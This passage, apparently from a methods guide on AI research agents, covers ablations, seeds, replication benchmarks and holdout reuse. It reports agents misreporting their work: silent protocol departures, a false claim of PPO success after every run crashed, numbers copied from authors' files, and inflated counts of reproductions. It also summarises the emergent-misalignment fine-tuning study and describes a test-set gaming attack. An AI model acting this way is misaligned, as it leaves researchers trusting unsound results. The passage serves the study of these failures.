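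An ablation can also change which runs finish. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a paper-writing system finished papers on all ten assigned topics, but on only six after its developers removed the part that repairs crashed runs. Those six were disproportionately easy topics, so averaging quality over only the finished papers would make the weaker system look better than it was.

The same study shows how a poor measure can mislead. Without a component that checks reported numbers against recorded measurements, five of the ten papers were accepted instead of three, but three of those five contained values that nobody had measured. The difference in acceptances could easily be luck, and somebody who judged the component by it alone would have deleted the component.

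### What replaces the part

Every ablation compares a part with whatever replaces it, and a well-known alignment experiment shows how much the choice of replacement matters. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none.

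To find the cause, the researchers first replaced the insecure code with secure code and kept the requests nearly the same. The misalignment disappeared, so the flaws in the code were necessary to produce it. They then kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The misalignment disappeared again, so the flaws were not sufficient, and what the model learned seemed to depend on the intention behind the code. With only the first control, the researchers might have blamed the insecure code alone.

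Even the second result depended on the measure. In 2026 a follow-up by several of the same researchers reported that models trained on the "educational" version do give misaligned answers when the prompt contains certain cues from the training context, which the standard questions lacked. The control had shown only that this behaviour was absent from one set of questions, not that the training was harmless.

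Agents make this mistake too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents' attempts at research similar to two machine-learning papers, whose authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that attempt, called this conclusion a huge leap.

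### How many seeds an ablation needs

With few seeds, an ablation can easily miss a real effect. Let *σ* be the standard deviation between seeds and *δ* the smallest difference worth detecting. The difference between two means of *n* runs each has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). To find a true difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, *δ* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

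*n* ≈ 16 (*σ*/*δ*)²

In the dashcam sweep, the five runs at a learning rate of 0.001 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 clips.

| Difference to detect | Seeds for each version |
|---|---|
| 5 clips | 4 |
| 3 clips | 11 |
| 2 clips | 25 |
| 1 clip | 98 |

The smallest numbers should be one or two higher, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With the usual five seeds, a researcher would detect a true difference of three clips only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the table would show no significant effect, and a careless reader would conclude that the part does nothing.

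Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences because an interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the noise of four means instead of two. Detecting an interaction of three clips takes about 22 seeds for each of the four combinations, or 88 runs, four times as many as for a simple difference of the same size.

Lange and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated their own system. They let two agents work in parallel, with or without access to each other's conclusions, and ran each version three times. The agents that shared knowledge made faster progress and ended slightly ahead, but the final difference wasn't significant. With three runs per version, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about three standard deviations or more. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit, and each additional run would have required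 an entire search.

Rerunning one implementation with 20 seeds also misses a source of variation specific to delegated work. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that an agent can implement the same description of an experiment in several ways that are all correct but subtly different. For an important ablation, a researcher could have two agents write the code independently and compare the results.

### Who picks the ablations

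A protocol can list the ablations in advance or let the agent propose them. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well language models propose ablations.

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the background, method and main results of a language-processing paper, named one component and asked them to design an ablation of it. The benchmark has 1,500 examples from 807 papers. Human experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and faithfulness to the paper. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts. The models' designs most often fell short on faithfulness, by contradicting the paper's set-up. An automated judge was almost no help in spotting these contradictions. It gave the lowest-ranked model 4.66 for overall quality, while the human experts' average for that model was 3.28.

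In that test, somebody had already chosen the component, whereas *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether models can choose ablations themselves. In 83 tasks, a model read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations, which a panel of models compared with those in the paper. In another 350 tasks, it read a full conference submission and proposed two missing ablations, which the panel compared with the reviewers' requests. In the updated results, the best system, GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, found 45% of the original ablations on average. Letting models work as agents, with tools and many steps, didn't help.

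The models were better at proposing to remove a part than to replace it, and the modifications they did suggest often just changed a hyperparameter value. This is a serious weakness, since 59% of the ablations in the papers were modifications, and a well-chosen replacement is often more informative than a removal. Ten doctoral students tried the first task on one paper each and scored 0.66 on a measure that combines finding the right ablations with avoiding irrelevant ones, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

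A proposal that isn't in the paper counts as wrong in this benchmark, even if it is good. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of the best model's proposals by hand and found only seven valuable ones that weren't in the papers, so the scoring marked few good proposals as wrong. But GPT-5.4 is no longer a frontier model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

An informal test from 2026 applied the same idea to AI safety. For each of four safety papers, the testers showed seven models the main finding, hid the follow-up experiments and asked for up to 64 proposals. The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments for one paper but two of seven for the follow-up to Betley's work. None proposed testing the "educational" control with cues from the training data, though Claude Fable 5 did after the testers revealed a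 related finding.

A critic noticed that the testers had claimed two models had memorised a paper published after those models' training data ended. The testers admitted that their check for memorisation was poor, but neither side thought memorisation had affected the results much. The critic worried more about the small number of papers and samples, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. The matching was also strict, so the test measures how well a model predicts what particular authors did and gives no credit for sensible alternatives.

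Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE* by having models choose the better of two safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement between humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing.

Agents also seem to prefer new ideas to checks. Of the 412 experiments that agents proposed and completed in Kanke's study, reviewers classed 24% as checking a claim in the original paper, and only 3% (14 experiments) as rerunning, varying or explaining one of its results. But Kanke had asked for novel research, so this may reflect the instructions more than the models' preferences. Researchers who want ablations should request them explicitly in the protocol.

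### Ablations in AI-scientist systems

Current AI-scientist systems have ablations built into their workflow. In *The Agentic Scientist*, they come after the search has selected its best program:

1. An agent adds extra measurements to the program, so that all later versions can be compared in detail.
2. An agent reads the differences between the code of the selected program and that of the initial one. It proposes baselines and ablations, each with a hypothesis and a plan.
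3. A separate agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant, infeasible or change more than one thing.
4. For each remaining proposal, an agent edits a separate copy of the selected program and scores it alongside the unchanged selected and initial programs, with several seeds if the researcher chooses.

Starting from the code makes it harder to overlook a change that the search made but nobody mentioned. The rule of changing one thing at a time prevents muddled comparisons, but when there are more than two parts, it can't show which ones overlap. Applied strictly, it would also rule out an ablation with a retuned learning rate, because the retuning is a second change.

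One of the system's own papers shows what conclusions such ablations can support. The task was to improve a method that turns each section of a long document into a small set of extra weights for a language model, then merges the sets so that the model can answer questions about the document. Redesigning the network that produces the weights, or adding training objectives, never raised accuracy above 51.7%. Making the merge depend on the question raised it to 90.8%, and better handling of the text raised it to 98.0%. The paper concluded that the bottleneck had been choosing the right section, not the network's capacity or the training loss.

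The jump to 90.8% is strong evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The second half is less certain, because a better network may help only once the system picks the right section, as with the search tree in the rendering program. To find out, an agent would have to retest the redesigned network with the new merge, on a task hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Readers often can't check whether such results are due to chance. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

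*The Little Scientist* (2026) uses a more informative design than single removals alone. Its full system requires an agent to write predictions, keep a model of causes and review its mistakes. The study removes these elements one at a time, then all together, and repeats the runs. A further version adds only the files back to the stripped-down system, as plain records, to test whether any benefit comes from the reasoning or just from keeping notes.

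Some systems also use ablation results to decide whether to change a method. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), one agent plans the ablations, another runs them, and a critic decides whether to keep the method or refine it, for example by removing redundant parts. In the two-by-two example, removing A or B alone lowers the score by only 1 point, so such a critic might delete both, which would lower it by 5 points. It is safer to delete one and repeat the ablation. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 4 points, so the critic would keep B.

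## Replications and silent departures from the protocol

An agent that replicates a published study has fewer decisions to make than one that runs a sweep or an ablation. The paper fixes the question, the data, the method and the measure, so anyone can compare what the agent did with what the paper specifies. The paper also gives the expected result, so the agent knows which number would count as success and can reach it without following the method.

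### Running the code, matching the number, testing the claim

Suppose a paper reports that a new dashcam classifier gets 124 of 150 clips right and the old one 119, and concludes that the new one is better. An agent's attempt could meet any of three standards:

1. The program runs to the end without an error.
2. The new classifier scores about 124.
3. The agent trains both classifiers under the paper's conditions and finds out which is better.

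Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee the next. A program can finish without having trained the right classifier, or print 124 because the agent copied the number from a results file that came with the code. Even a genuine 124 doesn't test the claim unless the agent also trained the old classifier. Scores of 121 and 116, however, support the claim even though they match neither published number.

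Agents sometimes have good reasons to change an experiment, for example when a dataset is no longer online. If the agent reports the change, readers can decide how much it matters. In a silent departure, the agent breaks the protocol without reporting it, so readers mistake the result for a test of the original design.

The original design isn't always clear, because a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). The agent has to guess some of the details, so a replication needs its own protocol that specifies which result to reproduce and how closely to match it.

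### Benchmark scores since 2024

The easiest case is reproducing a paper's results with its original code and data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can get the code running and answer questions about its output. In the hardest version, the agent gets no instructions beyond the original README file. The leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists scores of 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and 78% for the later Claude Opus 4.5, both with Claude Code as the surrounding software. Some of the remaining failures were grading errors. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's designers, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that it no longer posed a challenge.

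In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the right answer without reproducing anything, for instance by reading it from an output file that the original researchers had left in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to use these shortcuts. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100%, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. Five of the agents solved 93% of the tasks on average but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

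OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers without the original code. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the paper's authors helped to write. The best agent at the time scored 21%. The only score listed on LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a score tracker, is 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so current agents can probably do better. Scores include partial credit, so 63.5% isn't the share of papers that the agent replicated.

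*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) draws its 19 tasks from a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each task, the agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next, with or without hints. In June 2025, agents struggled even with detailed hints. That result predates most of the progress on CORE-Bench, so it does not show the limits of current agents.

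Agents do much worse when they have to write more of the code. *From Reproduction to Replication* reports an experiment in which agents had to fill in functions removed from working research code, and their success fell rapidly as more functions were removed.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, varies the same thing using 100 real papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance the experiment needing the least computing that supports the main claim, the number to reproduce, the tolerance and a computing limit. Agents then worked with whatever each paper's authors had released. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with code, data and trained weights, and on 27% of those without weights. On papers without code, where the agent has to write its own, the best rate was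 15%.

A language model audited all 400 attempts from their logs and outputs, and it agreed fairly well with human graders. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor credited them with 73. The agents' errors went in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and was credited with 27.

Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing power was rarely the problem. In 63 attempts, the agent's main mistake was writing the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46, it was running the wrong experiment, and in nine, it was reporting a number from the authors' files instead of measuring one. Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably score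 higher.

### An audit of thirty replications

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what an agent changes when an experiment is hard to run. Their software, ABE-Ralph, has an agent replicate a well-known machine-learning method and then audits the attempt. They applied it to 30 methods from 12 fields.

Before the agent starts, the software needs a contract, a structured text file that sets out what the replication must contain. Yu and colleagues print one that GPT-4.1 wrote for dense passage retrieval, a method that finds passages relevant to a question by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It specifies:

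- the claim, which is that the method finds relevant passages more often than BM25, an older formula based on shared words;
- the two datasets, the baseline and the measures;
- the expected values, such as 0.78 for the share of questions with an answer among the top 20 passages, with an acceptable range of 0.73 to 0.80;
- the results that would count as failure, such as BM25 doing as well or better;
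- a budget of 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The system also restricts how the agent can fix failed runs. If a run runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time and add up their gradients before each update, which leaves the training almost unchanged. It isn't allowed to shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, because that would be a different experiment.

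Three checks follow the run:

1. **Numbers.** If the new method beat the baseline in the paper, it must do so again, and its score *m* must be close to the published score *m*\*: |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ *ε*. With a tolerance *ε* of 5%, a dashcam score of 121 would pass against a published 124, because the relative error is 2.4%.
2. **Logic.** A language model in the role of a senior reviewer decides whether the evidence supports the paper's claims.
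3. **Code.** Software analyses the structure of the program and looks for the components that the contract requires, such as a particular type of layer.

Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but that only 13 of the 30 (43%) were free of what they call methodological hallucinations. The other 17 runs had 33 faults between them, of five types:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
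|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse: a core part is missing or something trivial replaces it | 5 (17%) | In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, the text generator failed and the agent substituted a lookup |
| Silent protocol degradation: the agent changes the data, training or set-up | 6 (20%) | For the search method ColBERT, the agent left out the misleading passages that the model needs to practise on |
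| Scale-driven conclusion inversion: a small run reverses the finding | 4 (13%) | With little data, a cut-down version of the image network U-Net beat the full one |
| Quantitative key mismatch: a correct result has the wrong label | 2 (7%) | The agent wrote "acc" where the software expected "accuracy" |
| Incomplete execution: part of the experiment is missing | 16 (53%) | For DDIM, a fast way of generating images, the agent completed 4 of 12 planned conditions, with one seed |

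These faults vary greatly in seriousness, and many aren't silent departures. A wrong label is a clerical error, and anyone who reads the results can see that a dataset is missing. Five of the 17 runs had only these two kinds of fault. Another run is classed as a method collapse because its training was unstable, but that is a failed attempt, not a change to the protocol. In the remaining 11 runs, more than a third of all runs, the agent changed, omitted or scaled down part of the method or set-up.

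The clearest silent departure was in the replication of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. All nine runs on simulated moving bodies crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control. It based this claim on CartPole, a simple balancing game that doesn't test continuous control because it has only two possible moves. The lookup example in the table is less certain, because Yu and colleagues also give another account of that run, in which the generator worked but answered from memory whenever the search for documents failed.

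All these rates come from ABE-Ralph's own runs, with the contract and the checks in place. Claude did the work and also served as the reviewer, but Yu and colleagues don't say which version did the work. Other agents without such a contract may depart from the protocol more often, but the audit includes no comparable counts for them. Yu and colleagues write that Claude Code on its own often removed parts of a network or reduced the image resolution to get a program to run, but they don't give a rate.

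Yu and colleagues gave four other systems the same contracts as instructions and scored all five for design, reliability, rigour and completeness. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100, Claude Code 51.0 and a single GPT-4o prompt 30.8. But they were testing their own tool with their own scoring formula, and they report no independent check of the fault labels. The software assigns those labels crudely, by searching the audit results for phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget".

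### Why matching numbers caught little

Yu and colleagues removed the checks one at a time to find out which ones matter. The full system's average score was 44.2. It fell by 0.7 without the number check, by 1.6 without the code check and by 5.5 without the logic check. They conclude that comparing numbers is a weak safeguard, because agents can easily produce plausible numbers by taking a shortcut.

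The conclusion is sensible, but the ablation is poor evidence for it. It removed instructions related to each check from the agent's prompts and measured the quality of the resulting work, not how many shortcuts each check caught. Yu and colleagues also don't explain why the full system scored 44.2 in the ablation and 58.8 in the main comparison.

The paper's pseudocode suggests a simpler reason for the small effect. In it, the number check only looks for an entry for each dataset and for the new method in the results file, without comparing any numbers, and the final verdict doesn't depend on whether the check passed. Removing this check would make little difference even if comparing numbers were an excellent safeguard.

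The other benchmarks provide better evidence. In the 20 flawed CORE-Bench tasks, a number that the agent had found rather than computed counted as correct. Comparing a copied 124 with the published 124 can't reveal the copying. Salunkhe and colleagues' auditor traced each reported number back to the run that produced it, so it gave no credit for copied ones.

The code and logic checks have gaps too. According to the pseudocode, the code check looks for the required components in the program, so it would pass a component that the program contains but never uses. The reviewer receives the paper's claims and the agent's own report, so it may well miss a change that the report leaves out.

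### How a small run can reverse a conclusion

Three of the four runs with an inverted conclusion produced the opposite of the paper's result. (In the fourth, the agent replaced the claim with a weaker one.) One of the three concerned the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network that relies on pretraining on a very large image collection. The agent instead trained it from scratch on a small dataset. The network's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, and older convolutional networks did better.

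A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the error rates of two networks, in per cent, depend on the number of training images *n*:

convolutional network: 10 + 200/√*n*

transformer: 5 + 400/√*n*

| Training images | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 9% |

The transformer can reach a lower error than the convolutional network, but it needs more data to do so. In a replication with 400 images, the convolutional network would do better. That result wouldn't contradict a paper's claim about 10,000 images. The five-minute limit in Karpathy's autoresearch can favour the wrong design for the same reason.

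Sometimes the protocol is at fault. The sample contract specifies a reduced-scale replication on a laptop. If the Vision Transformer contract set a similar budget, no agent could have repeated the pretraining, and a fair test was impossible unless the agent could download a pretrained model.

When replicating results for PEGASUS, a model for summarising text, the agent hit errors downloading the pretrained version and instead trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another, although the paper had ranked it first. Reporting the failed download would have been more useful than this comparison.

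A protocol can prevent such false refutations by stating the smallest scale at which the claim should hold. It can also allow the verdict "not tested" alongside "supported" and "contradicted", so that an agent that couldn't run an adequate experiment doesn't have to report success or failure.

### People and ChatGPT checking social science

All the replications so far come from machine learning, and none compares agents with people on the same studies. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, made such a comparison in economics, political science and psychology. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and the teams to three conditions:

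- Human-only teams could not use AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked.
- AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They weren't allowed to read the article, the code or the data, and could run only code that ChatGPT had written or that it could run itself.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study using the original data and code, find errors in the code or data, and propose two further tests of the findings. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the study's claims.

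| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organisers had already reproduced all the chosen results, so when an attempt failed, the fault lay with the team and not the study. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results at statistically indistinguishable rates, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, a statistically significant difference. A team can therefore reproduce the published number and still miss a mistake in how it was obtained. People weren't good at finding errors either, since teams missed 85% of the known ones on average.

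The paper came out in May 2026 but used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were about two years old by then. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass files and error messages to a chatbot, so the AI wasn't working as an agent in the current sense. ChatGPT could run only Python, while the studies used R or Stata. Brodeur and colleagues describe 37% as a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do.

More recent results support that description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, over 85% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and over 70% fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The second figure is more informative, because a random guess gets the sign right half the time.

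In a small randomised study with 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people who worked with an agent finished about twice as fast. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit. In 2024, ChatGPT made no significant difference to speed. AI-assisted teams may still overlook major errors, even when they reproduce papers faster.

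These studies all reuse the original data. The benchmark *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to an independent test of a claim. It contains 39 claims from social and behavioural science, and the agent has to find new data for them itself.

### What a failed replication means

In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but its result still didn't match the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a subtle mistake, the seeds or hardware changed the result, or the original paper was wrong, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines.

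How strongly a failure counts against the original depends on how often the replicator succeeds when a result is sound. Let *p* be the probability, before the attempt, that the published result is reproducible. Let *s* be the chance that the replicator reports success if it is, and *f* the chance that the replicator reports success if it isn't. After a reported failure, the probability that the result is reproducible is

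*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 80% and *f* is 5%. The success rates below come from Brodeur and colleagues' teams and from several of the best agents on the corrected CORE-Bench.

| Replicator | Success rate on reproducible results | Probability that the result is reproducible after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led team, 2024 | 37% | 73% |
| Human-only team, 2024 | 94% | 20% |
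| Leading agent, 2026 | 97% | 11% |

In 2024, an AI-led team's failure to reproduce a result was very weak evidence against it, lowering the probability that the result was sound only from 80% to 73%. A leading agent's failure in 2026 appears to be strong evidence, but only for work like that in CORE-Bench, where people had already confirmed that the code runs. For papers without code, the rate at which agents fail on sound results is unknown, because nobody knows how many of those results are sound.

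Silent departures affect *f*, so they mainly weaken the evidence from a reported success. If the AI-led team reports a success, the probability that the result is reproducible rises from 80% to 97%. But if the agent takes shortcuts and also reports success for 30% of the results that aren't reproducible, a success raises the probability only to 83%. When *f* equals *s*, a reported success doesn't change the probability.

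People often fail to replicate papers too. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes 255 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers, of which 162 succeeded. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study of eight language-processing papers in which only 25% of the attempts succeeded, even with the original code and data. An agent's failure on such papers may therefore be due as much to the published materials as to the agent.

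A second replication attempt may also give a different result. In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge counted at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Repeating an attempt with the same model is a weaker check than it seems, because both attempts may misread the paper in the same way.

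A failed replication can also reveal a problem with the paper that is unrelated to its claim. For seven of the RECLAIM papers, the released files gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that followed the text would run a different experiment from one that followed the files, and at least one of them could miss the published number even if the claim is true. In that case, the right conclusion is that the description needs correcting.

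A failed replication is stronger evidence against a claim if the agent has first shown that its set-up works. In the successful RECLAIM attempts where the agent had to rebuild a method, it typically checked the rebuilt part against a number from the paper before using much computing time. In the dashcam example, the agent could run the old classifier first. If it scores 105 instead of the published 119, something is wrong with the data or the code, and the new classifier's score means little. If both classifiers score 119, over enough seeds and at the original scale, the agent has real evidence against the claim that the new one is better.

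## Choosing the best of many runs

Luck can raise or lower the result of a single replication. A search produces hundreds of scores, and the agent usually reports the highest. Luck mostly raises that reported result, because a lucky run is more likely to score highest.

### The expected maximum

Suppose an agent tries *n* changes to a classifier and none of them has any effect. Every variant has the same true accuracy, and the scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. On average, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by *σ* times

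*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

where φ and Φ are again the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Any of the *n* variants could be the winner. If the winner's score is *x*, the other *n* − 1 must all score less, which has probability Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1). The table works this out for a spread of 0.5 percentage points between runs.

| Worthless variants tried | *E*ₙ | Apparent gain, one run each | Apparent gain, mean of five seeds each |
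|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 0.34 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 0.56 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | 0.72 points |

An agent that tries 100 worthless variants can therefore expect to report a gain of about 1.25 points. A single run has a 0.6% chance of scoring at least 2.5 standard deviations above its true value, but the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is 46%. Most of the inflation comes early, since the expected inflation is already 2.04 standard deviations with 30 variants. Averaging each variant over five seeds divides the spread by √5, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

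In a real search, some variants are better than others. If their true accuracies also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation *τ*, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

With *τ* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.5, the best of 100 variants appears to gain 1.40 points, but only 0.28 of those are real. Choosing the variant with the top score is still sensible, but that score is a bad estimate of how good the variant is.

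Luck with the clips and luck with the seed need different checks. Testing on fresh clips can reveal that a classifier merely suited the old ones. But a lucky seed may have produced a classifier that really is better and will also do well on fresh clips. Only retraining with fresh seeds can show that the method usually produces a worse one. Lucky seeds aren't hard to find. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites a 2021 sweep by Picard of up to 10,000 seeds on standard image benchmarks, where the average variation was small but some seeds did much better or worse than the rest.

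### When each score shapes the next run

If the researcher lists the variants before seeing any scores, correcting for luck is straightforward. For *k* models chosen in advance and *n* test examples, the probability that any of the scores is more than *ε* away from the model's true accuracy is at most

2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 4,000 test examples, this bound puts a single model's measured accuracy within 2.1 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The margin is 3.2 points for 100 models and 4.0 points for 10,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models, *k*, only through the logarithm of *k*.

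The formula doesn't cover an agent's search, because the agent chooses each new model using earlier scores, which depend on the test data. For the formula to apply, *k* would have to count every model the agent might have tried if the scores had been different. Ordinary significance tests on the search data fail for the same reason, as in Shin's wage regression example.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much damage one adaptive step can do. Applied to the 150 dashcam validation clips, half of them collisions, it works like this:

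1. Submit 100 lists of random guesses. Each gets about 75 clips right.
2. Keep the lists that got at least 75 right.
3. For each clip, take a majority vote among the lists kept, and submit the result.

The best of the 100 random lists should get about 90 clips right, by luck. The majority vote should get about 101, although nobody has looked at any of the clips. Each list that survives step 2 is slightly better than chance on these particular clips, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On new clips, the vote would be right half the time. In general, the attack's gain is proportional to √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions than the logarithm above.

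Honest analysts can do much the same by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 measurements of each example. The measurements were random noise and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout score was misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose measurements, a check that looks like good practice.

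### The reusable holdout

The simplest remedy is to use the holdout once, as Shin did. But a long project may need many checks, and fresh data are expensive. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult the same holdout repeatedly. The analyst never sees the holdout, only the answers of a program that controls it:

1. The researcher sets a threshold *T*, an amount of noise and a budget *B*.
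2. The analyst submits a model.
3. The program calculates the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
4. If the two scores differ by less than *T*, give or take some random noise, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added, and reduces *B* by one.
6. When *B* reaches zero, the program stops answering.

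Suppose *T* is six clips and the training and holdout sets have 150 clips each. If a classifier gets 128 training clips and 125 holdout clips right, the answer is 128. If it gets 135 and 122 right, the answer is near 122 and the query uses one unit of the budget. Because of the noise, no single clip has much influence on any answer, so the answers reveal little that an analyst could exploit.

For *m* questions, an error of at most *τ* and a failure probability of *β*, the holdout needs a number of examples of the order of

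(ln(*m*/*β*) / *τ*²) × min(*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*)))

The first factor is roughly the holdout size needed for *m* questions fixed in advance, and the second is how many times larger the holdout must be when the questions are adaptive. The second factor depends on how often analysts overfit, not on how many questions they ask. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the overfitting budget can grow almost with the square of that size.

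These results describe rates of growth, and the constants are enormous. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the exact conditions in the theorem require about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use. In their simulation, with 10,000 examples and a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When they made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

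An answer can be wrong by up to about *T* without triggering a correction, so a 4-point threshold is useless for confirming a gain of 1 point. Neural networks also often fit their training data almost perfectly. The gap between training and holdout scores would then exceed the threshold for nearly every submission, which would use up the budget. But the theorem doesn't require the comparison score to come from the training data, so a protocol could use the agent's search score instead. The program would then answer in detail only when the search score differed from the holdout score by more than the threshold.

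### The Ladder

A competition needs less than this. Its organisers want to know how good the best entry so far is, and can leave the others without a score. Blum and Hardt's Ladder takes advantage of that:

1. The organiser chooses a margin *η*.
2. A participant submits a model, and the program scores it on the hidden test labels.
3. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than *η*, the program announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of *η*.
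4. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

If the margin is five clips and the best score so far is 125, the Ladder reports 125 for a classifier that gets 129 clips right and 130 for one that gets 131 right. The first stage of the majority-vote attack yields very little against the Ladder, because most of the random lists produce no new information.

Since each announced improvement is at least about *η*, there can be only about 1/*η* of them. A short message listing when they happened and what the scores were is enough to reconstruct everything the participant learned. This limits the number of models that the participant could have ended up submitting, so the formula for a fixed list works again, with that number in place of *k*. For *k* submissions and the best choice of *η*, the error is at most of the order of

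(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

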